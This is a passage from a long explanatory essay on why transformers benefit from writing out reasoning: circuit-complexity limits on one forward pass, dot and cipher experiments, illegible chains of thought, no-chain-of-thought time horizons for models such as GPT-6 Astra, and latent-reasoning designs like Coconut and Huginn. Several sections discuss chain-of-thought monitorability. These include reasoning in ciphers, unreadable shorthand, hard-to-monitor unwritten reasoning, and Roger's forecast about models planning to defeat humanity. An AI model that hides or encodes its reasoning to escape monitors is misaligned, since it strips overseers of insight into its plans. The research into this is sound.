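Wentworth also recalled that people absorbed in a task usually have no monologue. The golfers talked to themselves more in tournaments, and verbal interference made cyclists do worse, so people often seem to use words when they are trying hard, but neither group was necessarily absorbed in the way he meant. The third commenter found simple tasks easier without a monologue and explicit reasoning easier with one, which fits the evidence better. Fernyhough and Borghi conclude that inner speech improves performance on a variety of tasks, especially difficult ones.

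Nedergaard and Lupyan recorded participants' education, though they didn't test the long-term planning that Cannell expected people to lose if they lost their inner monologue. In the group with less inner speech, 15 of 45 people had at least a bachelor's degree, including two with a doctorate or a degree in law or medicine. In the other group, 15 of 47 had at least a bachelor's degree, and none had a doctorate or a degree in law or medicine. These degrees take years of planning. The graduates with less inner speech may have used the inner speech they had, or planned on paper and in conversation, but they evidently didn't need a continuous inner monologue to earn their degrees.

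## Why writing out steps helps a language model

People with little inner speech can plan on paper, tap a finger to keep their place, or think for longer. A standard transformer has the same number of layers however hard the question is, so it can only work for longer by writing.

Any long enough series of dependent steps, in which each step needs the result of the one before, therefore has to go through the written text, as Korbak and colleagues argue. Extra helpers can speed up checking a pile of receipts, but they can't speed up a treasure hunt in which each clue gives the location of the next.

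Writing before answering increases a language model's serial depth, the number of steps it can compute one after another. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so if each layer counts as one step, a single pass allows 32 steps in a row. If the model first writes 1,000 tokens, it feeds each one back into its bottom layer, which allows about 32,000 steps. Many of those tokens will be words like "the" that don't advance the calculation, but even if only one in ten helps, that leaves about 3,200 useful steps.

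### Five cups and a list of swaps

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. A model reads a list of swaps, each of which names two positions, and has to give the final order. With six swaps, the cups move like this:

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 3 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 1 and 4 | D E A C B |
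| 2 and 3 | D A E C B |

If the model writes down the order after every swap, one letter per token, each token is easy to produce. The thousandth row would be no harder than the first, because the model needs only the row above and the current swap. In the last row, the swap is of positions 2 and 3, so the first letter stays D. The second letter is whichever letter was third in the row above, so the model looks that up and writes A.

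Each row carries very little information. Five cups can stand in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so a number from 1 to 120, which fits in seven bits, could replace the five letters. But the row contains everything about the earlier swaps that still matters, so the model can ignore them. A mistake in one row, though, carries over into every later row. If the model gets each row right 99.9% of the time, it will get through 1,000 swaps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

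In one pass, the model has to process the whole list before it writes anything. If it handled one swap per layer, a model with 32 layers could process only the first 32 swaps. It could process more by combining neighboring swaps. For example, the first two swaps together move the first cup to the end, the last cup to second place and the second cup to the front, whichever cups are in those positions. One layer could combine swaps 1 and 2, swaps 3 and 4, and so on, all at once, and the next layer could combine the results in pairs. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly but without limit, while the number of layers is fixed, so unless there is a faster shortcut, any such model will fail on a long enough list.

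### What fits into one pass

Computer scientists study such shortcuts with *circuits*. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. Its *size* is the number of gates, and its *depth* is the length of the longest path from input to output. Gates on separate paths can work at the same time, so even a huge circuit finishes quickly if it is shallow.

The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same however long the input is. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. A gate can take any number of inputs and compute AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY, which outputs yes if more than half of its inputs are yes. Without MAJORITY gates, these circuits can solve only the problems in a smaller class, AC⁰.

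One forward pass of a transformer can't solve any problem outside TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits of fixed depth with MAJORITY gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) outline the proof in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. They replace each part of each layer with a small circuit and stack these circuits in order. The stack has a fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed. It needs MAJORITY gates because attention averages over many tokens.

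The proof assumes *bounded precision*, meaning that the model stores each number with a limited number of bits, usually a small multiple of log n. For an input of a million tokens, log n is about 20 bits, enough to store a position in the text. If the number of bits is fixed regardless of input length, one pass can solve only problems in AC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that both limits on what one pass can solve are essentially exact, because transformers can solve every problem in the matching class if their lists of numbers may get longer as the input does.

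TC⁰ even includes multiplication. The method children learn takes many steps in a row, but a shallow circuit with enough gates can multiply two numbers of any length. So when models do badly at multiplication without written reasoning, this theorem can't explain it. The model may be too small to carry out the shallow method, or training may not have found it.

The cup problem is probably outside TC⁰. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a widely held conjecture about combining rearrangements of five objects. The conjecture applies only to five or more objects because rearrangements of four break down into simpler stages in which order doesn't matter, and a shallow circuit can handle each stage by counting.

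Swaps can be combined in pairs, which puts the problem in a class called NC¹, where a circuit's depth may grow like log n but each gate takes only a few inputs. Tracking five cups is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so if shallow circuits could do it, they could solve every other problem in the class. The claim that no transformer can track five cups in one pass through lists of every length therefore depends on an unproved assumption, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed a weaker claim as open, that TC⁰ is smaller than P. P is the class of all problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

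One could try to use a problem much like the cups to prove that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Göller and Manuel (2026) note in *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* that if the two classes differ, one can show it with a *regular language*, a yes-or-no question that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can answer by reading the input once. "Does cup A end up on the left?" is such a question because a machine with 120 states, one for each order of the cups, can answer it.

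Most specialists expect TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ to hold, but expert opinion is less reassuring than it used to be. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had assumed and which concerns how long certain search problems must take. The systems also proved that VP ≠ VNP, as many researchers expected, settling an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the 1970s.

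Even if the assumption is true, researchers can't use it to predict how much a particular model can do without writing, so they have to measure it. If each layer of Llama-3-8B could do one round of combining, its 32 layers would be enough for more than four billion swaps, far more than any list it will read. If the model fails at 50 swaps, the cause must be something else, such as its training or the limited size of its layers.

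For some problems, nobody knows a shortcut like combining swaps in pairs. One is working out what follows from a long set of rules such as "if the pump is on and the valve is open, the tank fills", where the conclusion of one rule may trigger another. This is one of the hardest problems in P, so a single pass can solve it in general only if TC⁰ = P. A single pass probably can't decide whether two points in a large network are connected either, according to *Let Me Think!* (2025), which argues that one long chain of thought can match exponentially many short ones. Asking a thousand copies of a model for an immediate answer and taking a vote wouldn't remove the limit, because the vote just adds one MAJORITY gate to a shallow circuit.

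### How much each written step adds

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it may write before answering. Feng and colleagues had already shown that year that written steps let a transformer solve one kind of arithmetic with remainders that it probably can't solve without them, but Merrill and Sabharwal's results cover whole classes of problems.

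The class L contains the problems that a computer can solve with only about log n bits of working memory, enough for a few counters. NL is the same except that the computer may also guess, and it succeeds if some series of guesses leads to the answer. Finding out whether a route exists through a city of one-way streets is among the hardest problems in NL. A computer with a few counters could guess each turn but couldn't remember everywhere it had been.

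| Number of written steps | For a 1,000-token input | What a transformer can solve | What a single pass would need to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Nothing outside TC⁰ | – |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Nothing outside L | – |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Every regular language, including the cups | TC⁰ = NC¹ |
| Proportional to n² | About 1,000,000 | Whether a route through one-way streets exists | TC⁰ = NL |
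| Any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems in P | TC⁰ = P |

A handful of written steps therefore adds little. Merrill and Sabharwal couldn't name a reasoning problem that a logarithmic number of steps would help solve, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list a tighter result that keeps transformers with that many steps inside TC⁰. Written steps help when their number grows in proportion to the size of the problem, as when a model writes one row per swap.

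The central result is a pair of inclusions. If CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens, then

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n),

where TIME and SPACE limit the steps and the memory of a *Turing machine*, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The left side means that each written token is worth at least one step of such a machine. Merrill and Sabharwal also prove an upper limit on time of roughly t(n)² + n² steps. The squares arise because every new token can draw on all the text before it, so later passes involve more work.

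The proof of the left side shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under its head, writes a new one and moves left or right. The transformer writes one token for each step, which records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer has no tape, so it has to work out what the tape contains from its own text. It adds up the past moves to find where the head is now. Then it finds the last time the head was at that place and reads the symbol the machine wrote there.

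This construction uses an idealized form of attention, which averages equally over the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest. It also slightly changes how a standard transformer scales its numbers and which tokens it can attend to. The upper limits hold with or without these changes. More importantly, the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that even when the number of steps is a fixed power of n, running a large model that many times would probably be impractical.

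### A code is enough

The transformer in this proof writes a log of states, symbols and moves rather than English, and it can solve every problem in P. Similarly, a model tracking cups could write letters, numbers from 1 to 120, or 120 invented symbols. It must be able to store an intermediate result and use it again, as many times as the problem requires. A loop inside the network could also make this possible without any text.

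The theorems therefore imply that, if their unproved assumptions hold, a transformer with a fixed number of layers must in practice write *something* to solve long serial problems. Merrill and Sabharwal trace this limit to the lack of recurrent connections, which would carry later results back into earlier stages of processing. Brains have many of these connections, so the theorems give no reason to think that people need inner speech.

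Cannell expected a monologue that people could read. The theorems about serial depth provide a better reason than speech does to expect some kind of running record in a transformer, but they don't imply that people could read it. Korbak and colleagues say that a model could in principle give its tokens meanings completely different from their usual ones, which people couldn't decode. Experiments are needed to find out whether English adds anything beyond storage.

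### Dots in place of reasoning

Replacing written steps with dots is a simple way to remove their meaning. The model still gets an extra forward pass for every dot, but the dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they can't carry a result back to the lowest layers. On the cup problem, 1,000 dots would give the model more room to combine swaps in parallel but no extra depth.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) replaced the reasoning of one of Anthropic's models with dots on eight multiple-choice tasks. The model did no better with the dots than when it answered directly, so its benefit from a chain of thought came from the content of the reasoning and not just from the extra forward passes used to generate it.

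Dots can still help when a problem splits into parts that can be solved in parallel. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained a small transformer with 34 million parameters to decide whether a list contained three items that added up to zero. A model can check many triples at once because no triple depends on another. The model with dots did better than one that had to answer immediately, and the gap widened as the lists grew to twelve items, even though the model without dots had trained for five times as many steps. But learning to use the dots was difficult. The training data had to include worked solutions that split the problem into parallel parts, and solutions in which each step depended on the last didn't teach the model to use them.

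In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported that newer large models, including Claude Opus 4.5, solve somewhat more math problems when given filler before an immediate answer. So Lanham and colleagues' result no longer holds for every model. Filler still can't replace writing out the order of the cups, because a model's answer stays within TC⁰ no matter how much filler it gets.

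### Reasoning in cipher

Replacing the written steps with dots removes both the words and the information, whereas a cipher keeps the information and changes only how it looks. In ROT-13, each letter moves 13 places along the alphabet, so "swap" becomes "fjnc" and "cup" becomes "phc". The sentences keep their grammar, and anyone with the key can recover every word. If writing out steps helped a model only by storing its results, the model should reason about as well in ROT-13 as in English.

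In *All Code, No Thought* (2025), Guo, Sleight and Roger prompted or trained up to ten models to solve math problems while reasoning in one of 28 ciphers. The models coped fairly well with well-known ciphers such as ROT-13, but their accuracy could drop a lot with obscure ones, even when they could accurately translate the same cipher into English. Models reasoned better in ciphers that were more common in the text they learned from, and extra training on a cipher helped only slowly.

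Less capable models have trouble even with ROT-13. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports that none of the open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) that its researchers tried could reason coherently in ROT-13 from a prompt alone. The researchers then trained one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, on reasoning converted into the cipher. On simple questions with several steps, it usually got the intermediate facts right, with the correct person in 73.5% of cases and the correct state in 83.7%. A fairly large model can therefore learn to reason in a cipher, at least on simple questions, but it needs deliberate training.

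These results count against the idea that English has a special structure that reasoning needs, because a cipher that only replaces letters has the same structure. Familiarity explains them better, since a transformer has learned from billions of examples how one English sentence leads to the next but has seen very little text in most ciphers. Splitting text into tokens may add to the difficulty. "Swap" is probably one token and "fjnc" several, so the model has to put each enciphered word together from unfamiliar pieces before using it.

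### Text that stops making sense

Reinforcement learning can unintentionally make a model's reasoning hard to follow. Jose examined 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). Apart from Anthropic's Claude models, they sometimes produced reasoning that neither people nor other AI models could understand, and then gave a readable answer. This happened more often on harder questions.

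The strange passages seemed to help the model reach correct answers. When Jose made a model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%. The model may have developed a private shorthand and stored results in it. But when Jose had models answer the same question many times, attempts with less readable reasoning were no more or less likely to be correct. If the shorthand were a better medium than English, the attempts that used it should have done better.

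The passages might also have worked like dots, by giving the model extra passes. Or removing them may in itself have hurt the model's performance. Removing half the lines from a student's exam notes would probably lower their marks, whether or not the missing lines were in a secret code. Jose's results show that models can reach correct answers through text that people can't follow, but they don't show how much of that text carries information.

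### Why the text stays close to English

Models trained mostly for correct answers still write recognizable English, which is odd if any code would do. Training on human text explains much of this. It teaches a model to write as people do, and it also teaches methods expressed in words, such as checking a sum by working backwards or splitting a proof into cases.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model already does at least occasionally. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1 of 20 attempts when it reasons in English, and would solve it in one of a million attempts using a more efficient private code. In 1,000 attempts at each, it will produce about 50 solutions in English and almost certainly none in the code. Training then makes English reasoning more likely and doesn't reinforce the code, even if the code would eventually have worked better.

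A model can change its language gradually more easily than it can find a whole new one at once, so the 1-in-a-million argument doesn't rule out gradual change. The model loses nothing by leaving out "the" or writing "swap 2,3 ok" instead of a full sentence. If developers also penalize long reasoning, each small cut improves its score. Over many rounds of training, the text could become as condensed as the inner speech of a cook who thinks only "lid", and as hard for an outsider to understand.

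Tokens of some kind may also have an advantage over richer signals. Fabien Roger, a co-author of the cipher study, has argued that choosing a single token picks out the important result and removes noise. When a model writes "62", a slightly imprecise internal estimate becomes exactly 62, and the next pass starts from that number. The choice also commits the model to one line of reasoning. This is a good argument for a code with separate symbols, perhaps with something like the structure Fodor had in mind, but it applies equally to words, numerals or squiggles.

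### The Translucent Thoughts hypotheses

In 2023 Roger used the argument from serial depth to forecast what the first AGIs would be like, meaning the first systems able to automate all cognitive tasks. His *Translucent Thoughts hypotheses* are that the first AGIs will have language models at their core, that those models won't be able to devise an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single forward pass, and that they will solve complex tasks by writing English text. He gave the three together about a 20% chance of being true if AGI arrives before 2030.

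To support the claim about plans, Roger estimated that models with much more than 2,000 layers would be too expensive to train before 2030, and that such a plan takes more than 2,000 steps in a row. He compared this with people, who need minutes to think up a complex deception. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so those minutes add up to more than 100,000 steps. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how much of a brain's work one layer can do, and Roger acknowledged that brains might use their steps less efficiently. It also assumes that training wouldn't build the plan, or useful parts of it, into the weights.

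So far, the forecast has done better than 20% might suggest. The leading general-purpose systems are built around language models and work through hard problems in text that is mostly English. The cipher experiments also support one of Roger's main reasons, that it would be hard to rebuild a model's skills in a new language. However, his definition of English was broad. It covered any language with a lot of human text, and a model could qualify even if its text was full of information that people couldn't read, as long as it used at least a little English. Many of the chains of thought that Jose found illegible would probably qualify.

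Roger also listed ways he could be wrong, and developers have since moved towards two of them. The first is that large amounts of reinforcement learning might produce a language more powerful than English. The illegible passages could be an early sign of that, though Jose found no evidence that they work better. The second is that a design with more internal steps might overtake the standard transformer. GPT-6 Astra adds internal steps by repeating layers, although it still writes out its reasoning. Even for people who agree with Brockman that Astra is an AGI, the forecast is still unresolved, because Roger's definition requires a system that can automate every cognitive task.

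## How much language models can work out without writing

Roger's forecast depends on how much a model can do in one forward pass. Researchers can't work that out for a particular model from the theorems about circuits, so they measure it. They have the model write only its answer, then look at how long people need for the problems it solves.

### Turning scores into minutes

The unit comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. As Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains, METR works out how often a model succeeds at each task, fits a logistic curve to the results, and finds the point where the curve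 crosses 50%. If a task takes people t minutes and the model's horizon is h, the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where p is the chance of success and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 10 minutes and k = 1, a model would succeed at 91% of one-minute tasks, half of ten-minute tasks and 9% of 100-minute tasks.

A *no-chain-of-thought time horizon* is the same measurement for a model that has to answer immediately. The minutes describe how hard the problems are for people, so a ten-minute horizon doesn't mean that a model fits ten minutes of human thought into its layers. A person may need ten minutes because they read slowly, lose track of a number and try two bad ideas before a good one. A model may already know the right method or try several at once.

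### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

*Think Fast*, a study from June 2026, assembled a large set of benchmarks to measure how much language models can work out without writing. It estimated a horizon of 3 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. The interval is probably so wide partly because success depends heavily on the kind of task as well as its length. GPT-5.5 solved all the arithmetic problems but only 3% of the KenKens, number puzzles somewhat like Sudoku.

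In September the same team tested GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks and published the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. In 31 benchmarks the answer is a single token, and in the other six the model must write a longer answer, such as a program, without reasoning first. The team told Astra to give the answer as the first token of its reply, without planning, checking or using scratch space, and it complied almost perfectly.

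| Correct without written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| Grade-school math problems | 84% | 97% |
| Competition math | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| False-belief stories | 59% | 99% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
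| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

The lookups are like the treasure hunt in which each clue gives the location of the next, and Astra made no mistakes even with ten lookups in a row. This is compatible with the limit on serial depth, because ten steps could easily fit into a few dozen layers. But a chain has to be longer than ten lookups before Astra needs to write anything down.

The comparison may slightly overstate Astra's advantage over GPT-5.5. The team gave Astra a new prompt that helped stop it from reasoning in writing, and GPT-5.5 might have scored somewhat higher with the same prompt. But the prompt is unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 55%.

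### Why Astra's horizon is uncertain

Fitting a curve to show where a model starts to fail requires many failures, but Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the set contains few long tasks. When the team fitted a curve to the 31 single-token benchmarks, they estimated a horizon of 2.5 hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to beyond the longest task in the set.

To get a more useful estimate, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of these tasks. This reduced the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. A commenter objected that the fitted curve doesn't predict these failures, so the team needed other evidence for them. The team replied that the curve isn't informative when a model solves nearly everything, and that Astra already does badly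 at short puzzles such as Sudoku.

It is hard to believe that Astra could do four days of work without writing out its reasoning, so the team is probably right about the failures. But the number of imaginary benchmarks to add is arbitrary. The estimate is 1.6 hours with a single benchmark of 32-hour tasks, and 13 minutes with twenty benchmarks starting at one hour. The team also tried leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved, which gave 9 minutes. Overall, they judge that the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

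They also calculated a separate horizon for each of the 16 benchmarks that allowed it. The median was only 2 to 3 minutes, and they suggest that this is the fairest number to compare with GPT-5.5's 3 minutes. That comparison understates Astra's improvement, showing almost none, because the calculation excludes the tasks Astra almost always got right, such as the lookups and false-belief stories, where it had improved a great deal. The raw scores are better evidence of progress than any of the horizons.

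Whatever the exact horizon, Astra's success falls slowly as tasks get longer. The curve with the imaginary benchmarks has h = 18.7 minutes and k = 0.554, which gives

p(1 minute) ≈ 84% and p(3 hours) ≈ 22%.

Without writing, Astra succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people about a minute and a half. It is therefore unreliable on many problems that people solve quickly, though it sometimes solves very long ones.

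*Think Fast* had forecast in June that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably passed 7 minutes within three months and may have passed 30.

### Forty minutes of competition math

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models before their release, measured the same ability using only math problems. Its results appeared in December in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Astra solved, without written steps, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Earlier models solved problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are.

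The Institute's first estimate for Astra, in September, was 30 minutes. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that one would have expected only 5 to 9 minutes from Astra's general ability. It also quotes two warnings that came with the estimate: the Institute had little time for testing, and *contamination* might have inflated the result. Contamination means that test problems, or close copies of them, were in the text the model learned from. It is especially misleading in this kind of measurement because a model can recall an answer in one pass however long the answer takes to work out, so remembering a few very hard problems could add many minutes to its horizon.

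The *Think Fast* team's follow-up contains some indirect evidence that Astra isn't just remembering answers. On their own set of competition problems, they added the numbers from 1 to 100 after the question as filler. Astra's score rose from 77% to about 87%, and with 500 numbers it rose to nearly 90%. Like the dots in earlier experiments, the numbers carry no information but give the model room for more calculation in parallel. This should help a model much more when it is working out an answer than when it is recalling one. However, these may not be the problems the Institute used, and filler didn't always help. On one strategy test with numerical answers, adding ten numbers lowered the score by 14 percentage points.

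GPT-6 Astra's repeated layers may explain some of its improvement. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that OpenAI's researchers studied models from GPT-5 to Astra and found that newer ones are increasingly able to solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps in detail. It says people can see less of the models' reasoning partly because the models are more capable, and also because of their design, their training methods and efforts to save computing power.

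Learning to predict text may teach models to solve problems without writing out the steps. Textbooks and papers often skip steps, going straight from an equation to its solution. A model predicts the solution more accurately if it can work out the missing steps in its layers, so training adjusts its weights to do this. If so, models will need written steps for fewer problems as they get better at predicting text, even if nobody changes their design.

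### Answers that come before the text

If a model can do this much without writing, some of its written reasoning may only describe an answer it already has. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested this on three versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They let each model write out its reasoning on a math problem, then cut the text off partway, for example after the first 10% of its sentences, and made the model answer immediately.

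A correct early answer means little if the model has already written it down, so Liu and colleagues also checked whether the answer appeared in the part they had kept. They combined the two measurements in a score,

LRS = ∫₀¹ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr.

Here a(r) is the share of problems the model gets right when given a fraction r of its reasoning, and g(r) is the share of those correct cases in which the text already contains the answer. If a model gets 60% of problems right when given 30% of its reasoning, and the text already contains a quarter of those answers, that point contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The score is the average of these values over the whole text.

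The models rarely had the answers to harder problems before writing them. The largest model scored 0.53 on grade-school problems in English but only 0.06 on problems from the AIME, a difficult American math competition. The smallest model's score fell from 0.38 to 0.03.

Liu and colleagues go too far when they conclude that, on the easier problems, the chain of thought mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed. If a model has written "42 + 20 = 62" and can then immediately answer 47, it can subtract 15 from 62 without writing, but it may still have needed to write the first line. Only the results with no written reasoning avoid this problem. In those results, the models solved about 20% of the grade-school problems in languages such as English, French and Chinese. Liu and colleagues also found signs that the models had memorized some problems, though they say this doesn't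 explain the whole effect.

Scores also depended on the language of the problem, with the largest model getting 0.53 in English but only 0.30 on the same problems in Swahili. Yet inside the models, the answer emerged in a similar way in every language, and the process looked most like the one for English. The models may use much the same internal method for every language but have more trouble getting to it from a question in Swahili.

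### How far ahead a model plans

Interrupting a model shows what it can answer, but doesn't directly show what its activations contain. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small separate network, called a *probe*, to read a model's activations at each point in its reasoning and predict what would come later, including the final answer. They did this for 12 kinds of task, using Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on those tasks.

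One task was to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. In 7 3 7 1 7, for example, the digit 7 occurs three times, so the answer is "odd". The model is given the whole list before it starts to write, so it could in principle work out the answer before writing anything. But while the smaller model was counting, the probe did no better than chance. The probe's accuracy passed 90% only after the model had counted the last digit. In another task, the model had to decide whether two points lie on the same loop of arrows, and the probe could read the answer only once the model had traced a complete path or loop in writing.

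The models probably hadn't worked out the answers, because they also did little better than chance on both tasks when they had to answer directly. The probe's failure alone wouldn't show this, since a probe can miss information that is stored in a form it can't read. The limit on depth may explain why the models failed with loops in large networks, but it can't explain why they failed to tell odd from even, because a shallow circuit with MAJORITY gates can do that for a list of any length. As with multiplication, there is a shallow method that the models evidently hadn't learned.

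On easier tasks, such as questions about common sense, the probe could often roughly predict the answer from the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues think this reflects quick pattern matching rather than a plan for the reasoning that follows. They used such signals to decide when Qwen3-32B could skip its written reasoning, which it could do on up to 16.2% of questions with hardly any loss of accuracy. The model tended to write out its reasoning on those questions but didn't need to, a distinction Korbak and colleagues describe as propensity versus necessity.

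The models in both studies are much weaker than Astra, which can solve most competition problems in the *Think Fast* set without writing. The limit of unwritten reasoning therefore depends on the model, and a problem that one model has to work through in text may take its successor a single step.

### Horizons with and without writing

Models can do far longer tasks when they are allowed to write. METR (2026) reports that, in its original data, the length of tasks these models could complete (their time horizon) doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR estimates a time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

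Those 12 hours are 18 times the Institute's 40 minutes for Astra and about 38 times the *Think Fast* team's 19 minutes. These ratios don't show how much more capable writing makes a model, because the horizons with and without writing come from different models. The tasks also differ. METR's are mostly about software, while the Institute used competition math and *Think Fast* mixed exams, puzzles and code. Different people set the times, too, and 40 minutes of a competition student's work isn't equivalent to 40 minutes of a programmer's. Even METR couldn't directly compare growth over the whole period when it revised its tasks in January 2026, because it hadn't retested the oldest models.

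Part of the gap also comes from the ability to act, rather than to reason. A model working on a software task can run its program, read the error message and try again, but a model that has to answer with its first token gets no such feedback. Witkin points out that METR's tasks also differ from real work because a program can score them automatically, they involve no other agents, and few penalize mistakes. A model's horizon might therefore be shorter on ordinary projects.

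Still, the lowest plausible value for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 hours, is five times the highest value in the *Think Fast* team's range for Astra, a newer model. This gap and the failures on loops and odd-or-even counts make it likely that writing out steps helps a great deal on long tasks. To measure how much it helps, researchers would have to give one model the same long tasks twice, with the same tools, and let it write out its reasoning in only one of the two runs.

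The results of such an experiment would be hard to compare with people's, because the people METR timed could write too. A programmer would probably need notes to finish a 12-hour project, whether or not she talks to herself.

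## Architectures that reason in vectors instead of words

Writing helps a transformer because it brings a result from the top layers back to the bottom ones. Before a model solving 42 + 20 − 15 writes "62", its activations must already contain that number in some form, so engineers could send the activations back instead of the text. Researchers call reasoning that stays in activations *latent reasoning*, and some call it "neuralese" when it replaces written reasoning.

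### Feeding the last vector back in

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, tried the most direct version on GPT-2, a small model that was already five years old. They named the method Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". In an ordinary model, the top layer produces a vector h_t (a list of numbers) at position t. The software uses it to pick a token x_{t+1}, looks up e(x_{t+1}), the fixed vector that stands for that token, and gives it to the bottom layer. Coconut leaves out the token:

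ordinary model: next input = e(x_{t+1})

Coconut: next input = h_t

A special marker after the question switches the model to reasoning in vectors, and another switches it back to writing words. Each vector goes through all the layers again, so it adds as much serial depth as a written token.

A vector can also represent several possible next steps at once. Hao and colleagues tested this with ProsQA, a set of puzzles in which the model has to find a chain of statements, such as "every grimpus is a rorpus", that links a name to the right category. In one puzzle, when they made the model switch to words after one vector, it gave "lempus" a 33% chance of being the next step, more than any alternative. When it switched after two vectors, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus". If the model had written down its top choice after one vector, it would have started with "lempus" instead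 of "grimpus".

Training took several stages. The model first learned from worked solutions in words. Hao and colleagues then replaced the first written step with vectors, then the first two, and so on until only the answer was left in words. They also ran the same stages without vectors, which makes the results much easier to interpret:

| What came before the answer | Grade-school math | ProsQA |
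|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Vectors, with staged training | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Vectors, without staged training | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Filler tokens, with staged training | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Nothing, with staged training | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Nothing, without staged training | 16.5% | 76.7% |

On the math problems, the vectors clearly helped, though written steps helped more. On ProsQA, the staged training accounted for nearly all of the improvement, since a model that went through the stages and then answered immediately got 95.5%. These scores don't show that the model needs to keep several options open in a vector, though it may well do so.

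### Running the same layers again

A *looped transformer* sends a result back to earlier layers before it produces a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one named Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters (stored weights). Its first two layers turn the text into vectors, e. A block of four layers, R, then runs r times, and two final layers, C, turn the result into probabilities for the next token:

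s_0 = random numbers

s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}) for i = 1, …, r

p = C(s_r)

Here s_i is the state after i loops. The block receives e again on every loop, so it always has access to the question. In the sum, one loop might add 42 and 20, and the next could use 62 as an input. Engineers call this design *recurrent depth*.

Geiping and colleagues randomly varied the number of loops during training, with an average of about 32, so that the finished model could work with few loops or many. At 32 loops, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers in a row, but the model stores only eight.

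Looping made a large difference on some tasks. On grade-school math problems, Huginn got nothing right with one loop and 35–42% right with 32, depending on how strict the marking was. It also wrote out its steps, so looping added to written reasoning rather than replacing it. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, Huginn came close to its best score with about eight loops.

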